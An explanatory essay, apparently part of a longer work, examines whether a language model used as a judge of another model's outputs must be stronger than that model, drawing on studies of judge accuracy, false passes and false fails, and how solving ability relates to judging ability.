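# Judging a model's outputs with a stronger model

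## What a judge model is and the argument for a stronger one

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores, accepts, rejects or ranks the outputs of another model, the generator. Developers use judges when a program cannot easily check the outputs. A summary or a travel blog post has many good versions, and older automatic metrics such as BLEU, which count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, miss most of what makes one version better than another. Human raters can recognize these differences, but they are slow and expensive. A judge is much cheaper, and developers can adapt it to a new task by changing its instructions.

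Common advice adds that the judge should be more capable than the model it scores. The hamel.dev developer guide *Can I use the same model for both the main task* recommends starting with the most capable models available and cutting costs later. This advice rests on several separate claims, some much better supported than others.

### How a judge works

*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes a judge as a function that takes the output to assess, the form of the assessment, the criteria and, optionally, a trusted reference answer. It returns a result, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. In practice, all the inputs go into one prompt, and the judge ends its reply with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

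*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an arithmetic problem in which Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $100 + $90 + $90 = $280. Suppose a generator answers $295.

The judge is given a question and an answer, and rates the answer from 1 to 10. If the answer is well presented but gets a sum wrong, a judge that works out the sum should give it a low mark, but one that goes by tone and tidiness may well give it a high one.

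In a pairwise comparison, the judge also sees a second answer, say $115, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 this pair. It judged $295 correct, writing out the three subtotals, $100, $90 and $90, and adding them up to $295. When they asked GPT-4 the question on its own, it answered $280.

With a reference answer, the prompt also contains the figure $280, and the judge has only to notice that $295 is a different number.

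In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of generators. Ten generators make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The order of the two answers can also sway the verdict, so careful evaluators ask twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Single scores require fewer judgments, but they blur small differences and may shift when the evaluator changes judges. According to the survey, the two forms can also disagree: a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second in a direct comparison. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

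### From Vicuna to MT-Bench

In March 2023, the research group LMSYS needed a quick way to compare its open chatbot, Vicuna, with commercial systems, so it asked GPT-4 to grade their answers. *Vicuna* (2023) reported that the chatbot reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but a footnote called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

MT-Bench was the more rigorous follow-up. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. They collected answers from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three open models of 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 and 58 human experts, most of them graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. In first-turn comparisons where both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert 85% of the time, and two human experts agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were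 66% and 63%.

The widely cited 85% figure leaves out ties, which removes about a third of the votes, including the cases where GPT-4's verdict flipped when the answers swapped places. Agreement also ranged from about 70% when the models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one model was much stronger. The experts voted for the answer they preferred, which is a looser standard than correctness.

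GPT-4 was also the strongest of the six models, so apart from its own answers, it judged only answers from weaker models. The study therefore showed that a strong judge was usable, but did not test whether the judge had to be strong. A second experiment, using 3,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, LMSYS's site for blind comparisons, offers some evidence. GPT-4 agreed with people on 87% of the clear verdicts, Claude-v1 on 84% and GPT-3.5 on 83%. However, the weaker judges reached fewer clear verdicts, and with ties included, agreement was 64% for GPT-4, 53% for Claude-v1 and 54% for GPT-3.5.

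The practice soon spread to public rankings. By June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* listed the grades GPT-4 gave models on MT-Bench beside ratings based on 42,000 human votes and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

### Counting a judge's errors

For outputs that are either right or wrong, evaluators compare the judge's verdicts with the ground truth, meaning the verdicts they accept as correct from an answer key, an executed test or human experts. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, 900 of them correct, and a judge rules on each.

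| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Output is wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 20 wrong outputs that the judge accepts are false passes, and the 90 correct outputs that it rejects are false fails. The judge's true positive rate, the share of correct outputs that it accepts, is 810/900, or 90%. Its true negative rate, the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, is 80/100, or 80%. Its agreement rate, the share of all verdicts that match ground truth, is (810 + 80)/1,000, or 89%.

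A judge that accepts everything would be right about the 900 correct outputs and wrong about the other 100. Its agreement rate would be 90%, one point higher than that of the previous judge, which caught four out of five errors, but its true negative rate would be zero. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, such a judge gives a generator a perfect score regardless of the generator's true accuracy.

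Real judges can come close to this. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback that models had written about 366 incorrect high-school programs. The judges correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Agreement can also mislead an evaluator who has to choose between two judges. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe such a choice in *Balanced Accuracy*, using a set of 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. One judge agreed with the labels 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the first missed 36 violations and the second missed 20. They recommend replacing agreement with balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. The judge in the table scores 85% on this measure, and the judge that accepts everything scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Pairwise comparisons mostly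 avoid the problem, because the better answer is about as likely to come first as second, so a judge cannot do well by always giving the same verdict.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

A judge can be stronger than a generator by being larger, with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It can also be better at the task, so that it would solve more of the same maths problems or write better summaries. Or it can be better at judging, so that its verdicts match ground truth more often. "The most capable model" could mean any of these.

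Models that are better at answering questions are usually better at judging answers too. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that bigger models were generally more accurate at both. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that better solvers were, on average, better judges.

But there are large exceptions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) compared seventeen judges on the same pairs of answers. The pairs from RewardBench cover chat, safety and reasoning. Those from JudgeBench cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and the better answer in each pair is the objectively correct one. Four of the judges show how far size and judging skill can diverge.

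| Judge | Parameters | RewardBench accuracy | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | 8 billion | 94.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | undisclosed | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 90.1% | 77.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 88.9% | 71.1% |

Skywork is a reward model, which returns a number for each answer and writes no text, so it could not attempt the questions. It still scores slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's flagship models, on RewardBench, but 22 points lower on JudgeBench, so which of the two is the stronger judge depends on what they are judging. Qwen3.5 beats GPT-OSS, a model more than four times its size, on both benchmarks, though some of that gap may come from GPT-OSS more often producing malformed replies, which count as errors. GPT-OSS was ahead on two other tasks in the same study, checking answers against evidence and checking them against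 an answer key.

Training can also make a model a better judge without making it better at writing answers. The open model Vicuna-13B was originally nearly useless as a judge, giving the same verdict at most 16% of the time when the answers were swapped. Zheng and colleagues then trained it on 20,000 human votes only to pick the winner. The trained model agreed with people on 85.5% of clear verdicts, close to GPT-4's 87%.

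Judging also takes more than one skill. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared sixteen small judges that were given the answer key. With each model at its better setting, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini reached 88.2% accuracy, ahead of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 86.8%. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was the most accurate at judging whether answers were right or wrong. But it came ninth at rating whole conversations from 1 to 5, where a version of the same size with extra training in reasoning came first. The conversation ratings were compared with those of two much larger models, so that second result measures agreement with big models, not with people.

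Parameter count is at best a rough guide to a judge's strength. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimated how sharply each of its judges separates good answers from bad ones and found only a noisy relation with size. A judge's strength also depends on how long it reasons. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which has judges assess agents that operate a computer, a smaller model with more time to reason often did better than a larger one with less, and at lower cost.

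Only one of the three senses of "stronger" gives a claim worth testing, which is that the judge should do better than the generator on the kind of task in question. If "stronger" meant "better at judging", the advice would be true by definition, and if it meant "larger", there are already too many counterexamples. A judge that is stronger at the task is often the larger model, but it need not be.

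### High stakes and high volume

How much a judge's errors matter depends on what people do with the verdicts. Scoring is high-stakes when an error of a few points could change what somebody does. The clearest example is a release decision, where a developer ships a model or holds it back partly based on measured pass rates. Collot and colleagues stress that judges' estimates feed directly into such decisions. Safety claims are at least as sensitive. If 2% of a model's replies are dangerous and the judge misses half of them without flagging any safe ones, the developer publishes a rate of 1%. Published rankings are high-stakes because buyers and researchers rely on the order, and adjacent models may be less than a point apart.

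In high-volume screening, where a judge filters training data, rewards a model during training or checks each new version of a product, the total cost matters much more than any single verdict. Li, Miao and colleagues put the price of GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting at about $12 per 1,000 judgments. At that rate, a million judgments cost about $12,000, and the cost recurs with each new version or dataset. *PentestJudge* (2025), a paper on how to judge agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, notes that a judge is most useful when it is faster and cheaper than the generator, but that larger models tend to do better on nuanced cases.

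The case for a stronger judge is easiest to make when there are few outputs and the consequences are large. But mistakes can also matter in training, where the judge scores many outputs, because a judge that makes the same mistake throughout a run can teach that mistake to the model it rewards.

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the argument for using a stronger judge in high-stakes scoring runs as follows.

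1. **Skill at a task carries over to judging it.** GPT-4's verdict on the $295 answer shows that the carry-over is imperfect, and Sun and colleagues found that models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve. The premise needs only a tendency, but a reliable one.
2. **Weaker judges miss errors.** They must let through more wrong outputs than a stronger judge would. A weak judge that erred only by being too strict would be a different problem.
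3. **In high-stakes scoring, those misses change the result.** False passes that lift every generator's score equally leave a ranking as it was. They can still ruin a safety claim.
4. **Nothing cheaper prevents them.** Rival remedies include a reference answer, a rubric (a list of criteria for the judge to check) and a program that runs the code.
5. **Strength brings no offsetting bias.** One candidate is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants.
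6. **The gain is worth the price.** This depends on how many outputs there are and on what an error costs, so it can hold for a release decision and fail for a data filter.

The advice to use a stronger judge depends more on some of these premises than on others. If skill at the task did not carry over to judging, an evaluator would have no reason to consider a model's general ability and should test candidate judges on labelled examples instead. If a reference answer prevented the same errors as a stronger judge, the stronger judge would still work but would be a needless expense. It would be worse if a bias grew with the judge's strength, because the evaluator would pay more and get a different error.

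The argument also depends on a stronger judge being available. When the generator is already among the best models, as when a leading laboratory evaluates its newest system, there may be no stronger model to use. The evaluator then has to rely on the cheaper remedies, even if they work less well.

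## Whether a judge must be able to do the task it judges

The argument's first premise is that skill at a task carries over to judging it. The simplest reason to believe this is that a judge with no answer key often has to work out the answer itself before it can compare it with the model's. For example, to check the claim that Benjamin's books cost $295, the judge has to add up the prices.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much of the difficulty of judging an answer lies in working out the correct one. In one experiment, DeepSeek V3 marked another model's answers to hard maths problems, once without seeing the correct answers and once with them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the ground truth and 1 is perfect agreement, its verdicts scored 0.72 without the correct answers and 0.98 with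 them.

### When checking is easier than producing

A judge can sometimes check an answer without having to find it. For example, factoring 8,051 by trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5 and so on) takes 23 attempts, but confirming that 83 and 97 are its factors takes one multiplication.

The difference between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old public challenge. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the work at about 4,900 days on a single graphics processor and the cost at roughly $414,000. Checking the result still takes one multiplication, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second.

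*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference in difficulty between producing a solution and checking one to search. Anyone who can check a solution can in principle also produce one, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. Producing is harder because there may be far too many candidates to test. The P versus NP problem, an open problem in computer science, is whether a shortcut past this search always exists.

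A model can learn to check solutions that it cannot produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used a puzzle in which the solver is given a network of points joined by lines and must find a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip may take a very long search, but checking one only requires following it. The researchers trained a language model with a billion parameters to prefer valid trips to invalid ones, and it learned to tell them apart without learning to find valid ones itself.

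In all these examples, the solution includes the evidence needed to check it. When that evidence is missing, judging can be harder than doing the task. For example, someone can quickly make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. But as far as anyone knows, a judge who sees only the product must factor it to decide whether it has exactly two.

### A proof, a fact and an essay

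In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest that checking a proof may require some ability to solve such problems, even though a judge can go through the proof line by line. They used 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, and 29 judges then marked the same steps. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 87%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had 54%, barely better than a judge that accepts every step, and its scores imply that it rejected only about one wrong step in ten. Judges that were better at solving such problems tended to mark the steps more accurately.

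Two of the errors show why a judge might need to be able to do the task. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split the problem into cases and left one out. A 36-billion-parameter judge from ByteDance accepted both solutions. To notice a missing case, a judge has to work out which cases the proof needs, which is part of writing the proof.

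Pandit and colleagues also had the three generators mark their own solutions. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. The researchers take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a judge that accepted every step would also be correct on the share of steps the model had got right, so the comparison shows only that the models usually did better than accepting everything, which is a low bar.

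A factual claim with no source gives the judge no steps to follow. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, and it was right about half the time. When they showed the model a score and asked whether it was correct, the model accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. Recognizing a fact is easier than recalling it, but part of the difference is that guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no basketball scores.

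The advantage of recognition over recall also depends on how often the model's training data mention a fact. If they barely mention it, the model can neither recall nor recognize it, and if they mention it often, the model can do both. So a judge can be useful on facts that it can recognize but not recall. It can't help with facts that its training data never mention.

Another result from Davidson and colleagues also counts against the premise, because it suggests that being able to do a task is not enough to judge it. They taught open models invented facts, then trained them on a changed version of each. When asked, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A judge in that state can answer a question correctly and still accept a wrong answer to it.

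A judge has no exact test for the quality of an essay. *Rubric Curriculum RL* argues that evaluating an essay is still easier than writing one, because a writer has to search a vast space of possible essays for one that is both good and new. But the evaluation is only approximate, so picking the essay that a judge rates highest improves the expected quality without guaranteeing a good essay. Davidson and colleagues note that models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own without being able to match them. *LLM verification* (2025) likewise counts whether a joke is funny as easy to check, because human judgment settles it. However, Wei points out in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that checking an essay's factual claims can take longer than writing the essay.

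### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) compared solving and judging on the same problems. Its test was built on a version of the first premise: a model that cannot reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Tan and colleagues took hard questions with known answers from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and for each remaining question they paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer. GPT-4o-mini also checked the marking, and they discarded answers on which it disagreed with the automatic marker, since these had usually failed only on format. That left 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

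Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so style reveals little about which is correct, and a judge cannot simply favour its own writing over another model's. One pair answers a question about the capacity of a noisy communication channel, where the limit is on the power of the channel's output, meaning signal plus noise. The correct answer subtracts the noise power from the limit first and gets 0.5 bits, while the incorrect one uses the whole limit as signal power and gets 0.79 bits. Both are short and fluent and use the same formula, so the judge has to notice that the limit includes noise.

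Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped. Tan and colleagues counted a verdict as right if the judge picked the correct answer both times, or picked it once and declared a tie once, and counted everything else as wrong, including verdicts that flipped with the order. Random guessing would score lower than the 50% they give for it, because a judge that tossed a coin each time would pick the correct answer both times in only a quarter of the pairs. A score just above 50% is therefore poor, but better than guessing.

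GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues used the second prompt to compare models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%, the largest Llama 3.1 model 57%, the smallest Llama 3.1 model 41% and Claude 3 Haiku 33%. Models trained to reason at length did much better, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 73% and o3-mini 81% at its highest reasoning setting. Li, Miao and colleagues measured 93% for GPT-6 Astra in their 2026 comparison of seventeen judges.

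Reward models, which write no text, scored between 59% and 64%. One built on the smallest Llama 3.1 model scored 62%, while the original model scored 41% as a judge. This is good evidence that a judge does not need to be able to write a solution, although the scoring method helped the reward models. They rate each answer separately, so their verdicts cannot change with the order of the answers.

Tan and colleagues then had four models solve the problems themselves.

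| Model | All problems: solved | All pairs: judged correctly | Coding: solved | Coding: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Across all subjects, the four models rank in the same order at solving and at judging, and three of them have nearly equal scores on both. Seeing a correct answer beside a wrong one gave those three almost no advantage over solving the problem from scratch. With only four models, this evidence is only suggestive, and the results differ greatly between subjects. All four models judged better than they solved in maths, where GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly, but they did worse at judging than at solving in coding.

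Tan and colleagues also built 270 new pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45% on these pairs, while GPT-4o's fell only from 57% to 54%. This supports the idea behind the design, since a model seems to judge badly on questions to which it gives both right and wrong answers.

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) report a parallel to the coding result in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, which uses 324 subtly wrong programs from programming contests. The researchers asked models for an input that would make each program fail, then ran the program to check. Based on its contest rating, o3-mini could solve about 48% of the problems, but it found failing inputs for only about 9% of the programs. Showing it a correct program made almost no difference, so not knowing the solution cannot have been the main obstacle.

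Sinha and colleagues chose programs whose bugs were hard to find, and finding a failing input takes more work than declaring a program wrong. Even so, being able to write a correct program does not guarantee being able to find the bug in someone else's.

### From whole datasets to single questions

Tan and colleagues concluded that judging ability is highly correlated with solving ability. Zeng and colleagues (2025) had argued that the two do not necessarily go together. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Before You Judge* that both studies used only a few benchmarks and relied on averages over whole datasets. Such averages can show that better solvers are better judges, but not whether a model judges a particular answer well because it can solve that question.

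Lin and colleagues tested eleven models on 21 tasks, including university-level knowledge, school maths and writing. Each model answered the questions itself, then judged answers from three weaker models without seeing the correct answer. On average, the models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, as Tan and colleagues had found. Each model also seemed to judge far better on the questions it had answered correctly. On the knowledge questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 91% as a judge when its own answer was right and 35% when it was wrong.

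Those two figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. This score depends heavily on how many of the answers are correct in the first place. Suppose the generators got 85% of the easy questions right and 20% of the hard ones. A judge that accepted every answer without evaluating any of them would score 92% on the easy questions and 33% on the hard ones.

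The judges did lean towards acceptance. On the knowledge questions, they called answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than the answers were correct. When a judge had answered a question correctly and the generator had not, even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60%. They often accepted wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

To separate a judge's own ability from the quality of the answers it saw, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each question, let G record whether the judge answered correctly, J whether its verdict was correct, and A whether the generator's answer was correct. The correlation between G and J, with the influence of A removed, is

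r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

For instance, if the raw correlation between G and J is 0.4, and A correlates 0.5 with G and 0.6 with J, the partial correlation is only 0.14. Most of the raw correlation comes from easy questions, which the judge and the generator both get right.

Across eleven judges and three representative datasets, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3, and none was above 0.5. Some of this weakness is statistical, because the best judges answered almost all the school maths problems correctly, which leaves little variation to correlate. But the correlations were also low on the harder knowledge questions, from 0.13 to 0.29.

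Whether a judge can solve a question can be only weakly related to whether it judges answers to that question correctly, even when better solvers are clearly better judges on average. An evaluator choosing between judges can still expect the better solver to be the better judge, but a judge's ability to answer a particular question is not enough reason to trust its verdict on it.

Lin and colleagues then had each judge write its own answer first and use it as the reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were now above 0.5. Much of that increase follows from the method, because a judge that compares outputs with its own answer reaches the right verdict when that answer is right and rejects correct answers when it is wrong. Whether the verdicts improved matters more, and that depended on the judge. On the knowledge questions, they improved only for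 judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly.

This probably explains part of the disagreement between the earlier studies. When Tan and colleagues compared solving with judging, their prompt told the judge to write its own answer first, and Lin and colleagues found a strong link under that condition.

### Reading off a verdict and deriving one

A judge can read a verdict off the text when the prompt and the output contain everything it needs and checking is much easier than doing the task. For example, it can see whether a reply is in French, whether a summary stays within 200 words, or whether two proposed factors give the right product. It has to derive the verdict when it must redo part of the generator's work or supply knowledge that the text lacks, for example, to find the price of the books, the case missing from the proof, the score of an old basketball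 game, or the input that breaks the program. A trusted reference answer can let the judge read off a verdict it would otherwise have to derive, which is why DeepSeek V3 did so much better when it was given the correct answers.

Many outputs have some qualities that a judge can assess without being able to do the task and others that it can't. A judge that is weak in history can still assess whether a history essay is well organized and on topic, but it cannot check whether the dates are right. If it gives the essay a single mark out of ten, readers can't tell from the mark that the dates went unchecked.

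The first premise is therefore too strong if it means that a judge must always be able to do the task. A judge needs this ability only when it has to derive its verdict, and then only for the part of the work that the verdict depends on. Models that are better at the task are, on average, better at that part too. Even a capable judge can reach a wrong verdict, because it may not use its ability. GPT-4 could calculate the price of Benjamin's books correctly, but it accepted the wrong answer of $295.

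## Which errors weaker judges miss

The second premise is that weaker judges pass more wrong outputs than stronger judges. Testing this requires counting false passes and false fails separately, because they have different causes.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems and then judged solutions from all fifteen models, without seeing reference answers. The 4,444 problems came from twelve benchmarks, eight on maths, one on college-level knowledge and three on reasoning in ordinary language.

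Each model attempted every problem 64 times. A model's success rate measured its ability, and the average success rate on a problem across models measured how easy it was. The judges then ruled on eight of each model's attempts at each problem, four correct and four wrong where the model had produced enough of both.

### Correct answers to hard problems

Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four groups by difficulty. As the problems got harder, judges rejected correct answers more often, with true positive rates falling steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. They did not consistently accept more wrong answers, since their true negative rates showed no clear trend.

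Some of these false fails came from mistakes in the judge's own solution. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The probability that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because Bob must pick one of the two balls that now share a colour, out of six. A 3-billion-parameter model got this right. GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed that two of the six outcomes were favourable, but gave the correct answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

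To find out how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read thousands of GPT-4o's verdicts on correct answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false fails contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. The rest must have had other causes, or contained mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini overlooked.

Some false fails are also debatable. One question states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer in the key is "uncertain", because nothing in the question rules out a mammal that is also a reptile. A Qwen2.5 judge with 72 billion parameters rejected "uncertain" in favor of "no", as many people would.

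On the hardest multiple-choice reasoning questions, judges did worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options, and the judge always picks a wrong one and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every correct answer, so its true positive rate is zero. It accepts about half of the wrong answers, because about half match its own, so its true negative rate is about 50%. Its balanced accuracy is then about 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

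### Wrong answers from able generators

False passes depended much more on which model had written the answer. In maths, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much better generator. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in all three subject areas and with nearly every judge. The share of correct answers that judges accepted was mostly above 70% and rose slightly as the generators improved.

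Better generators fail mainly on harder problems, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. A smaller distortion may remain because, when a very able generator disagrees with the answer key, the key is more likely to be wrong, in which case a judge that accepts the generator's answer has made no error.

One problem shows why capable generators' errors are hard to catch. Paul and Jesse each choose one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random, and the task is to find the probability that the two numbers have an even sum. The sum is even if both numbers are odd (25 of the 36 cases) or both are 2 (one case), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18.

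Llama 3.1 8B listed these cases correctly and stated that 2 plus an odd prime gives an odd sum. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including those with odd sums, and concluded that the sum is always even. The Qwen2.5 judge identified the contradiction, calculated a probability of 13/18 and rejected the answer.

GPT-4o answered 25/36 because it left out the case where both people choose 2. The rest of its reasoning was consistent, and the same judge accepted the answer. The judge had shown that it could solve the problem, but with no visible contradiction, it followed GPT-4o's reasoning instead of checking it against its own solution.

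GPT-4.1-mini also searched 98,782 wrong solutions for the kinds of faults Llama made: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. The better the generator, the fewer of its wrong solutions had such a fault. The remaining errors are mostly ones a judge can find only by thinking through the problem, like the missing case in the olympiad proof.

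Omissions may be difficult for judges of any size. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) removed a necessary calculation step from correct solutions, and judges still accepted between 78% and 99% of them. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, accepted 95.3%, more than a much smaller one did. But the task was only to judge whether the answer followed, and a reader can often fill in a missing step, so accepting these solutions was defensible. The result shows that judges pay little attention to gaps, but it doesn't show that they accept bad reasoning.

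### How much a better judge helps

The fall from 68% to 17% came from changing the generator, while the premise is about changing the judge. The result is still relevant because the gap in ability between the two is probably what matters. The Qwen2.5 judge is better at maths than Llama 3.1 8B but worse than Qwen3-32B, which has less than half as many parameters as the judge. On one group of hard problems, the judge solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%. The judge therefore caught most of the weaker model's errors but few of the stronger model's.

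Zhou and colleagues also compared judges of different ability on the same answers. Overall, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's ability to solve the problems, as JudgeBench would suggest. But the benefit of a better judge depended on the problem's difficulty.

| Average success rate on the problems | Effect of a better judge |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Balanced accuracy in maths levels off at about 65%; other subjects show almost no gain |
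| 40–50% (medium) | Balanced accuracy rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | Balanced accuracy rises steadily at first, then sharply among judges that solve over about 90% of the problems |

On hard problems, even the best of the fifteen models solved too few to be a reliable judge. On the easiest problems, almost every judge could find the answer, but some were better at noticing subtle mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 percentage points.

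Better judges might still help on hard problems, even though the results levelled off there. "Hard" meant hard for models of that period. The experiment included no judge that could solve nearly all of these problems, so it cannot show how well such a judge would have done.

The same caution applies to the study's most discouraging result for anyone paying for a strong judge. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as judges, discarded the answers each one rejected, and measured how much the share of correct answers rose. Filtering with a good judge made a large difference when the generator was weak. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Google's Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters from 10.3 points to 2.5.

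With a strong generator, filtering with either judge added no more than about 10 points, and GPT-4o did little better than the 7-billion-parameter judge. On the reasoning questions, both judges accepted more than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted more than the small judge. GPT-4o stayed slightly ahead overall only because it rejected fewer correct answers.

But GPT-4o was hardly stronger than the better generators. It had a success rate of 95.2% on the 181 maths problems, against 93.8% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. So neither judge in the comparison had a clear lead over the model it was judging. The result is a good reason not to pay more for a judge just because it is better than another judge, but it isn't evidence against using a judge that is much stronger than the generator, where one exists.

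### Tests with newer models

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and the best current ones are far more capable. Zhou and colleagues also tested three newer kinds of judge: two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. All three still caught fewer errors as the generators improved. The reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems than on harder ones, a trend the original judges had not shown.

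*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models, including reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, on nine benchmarks. Larger judges rejected fewer correct answers, but their acceptance of wrong answers followed no consistent pattern and often increased with size. Judges that were better at solving problems accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from unrelated model families, but more from themselves or closely related models.

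Part of that increase is probably the effect Zhou and colleagues found. When a model judges itself, a better judge is also a better generator, and a better generator's errors are harder to catch. But Lu and colleagues also found that judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. So a stronger judge from the generator's own family may catch fewer errors than its ability suggests.

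No one appears to have repeated the full fifteen-model experiment with 2026 models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest, pairing five generators with weaker judges. Two of the pairs worked on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%, while its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%. The other three pairs were open models working on programming contest problems.

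When the generator argued for its answer, the judges tended to agree, whether or not the answer was right. Elasky and colleagues then had the stronger model act as a critic that could support or dispute the answer. In three of the five pairs, including both ARC-AGI-2 pairs, the critic reduced the judge's false pass rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false fails about the same. In those pairs, the weaker judges had been accepting errors that a stronger model could identify, as the second premise predicts.

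In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It solved more problems than the judge, by 9 points in one pair and 13 in the other, but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but these two show that a better solver doesn't always catch more errors.

### Leniency

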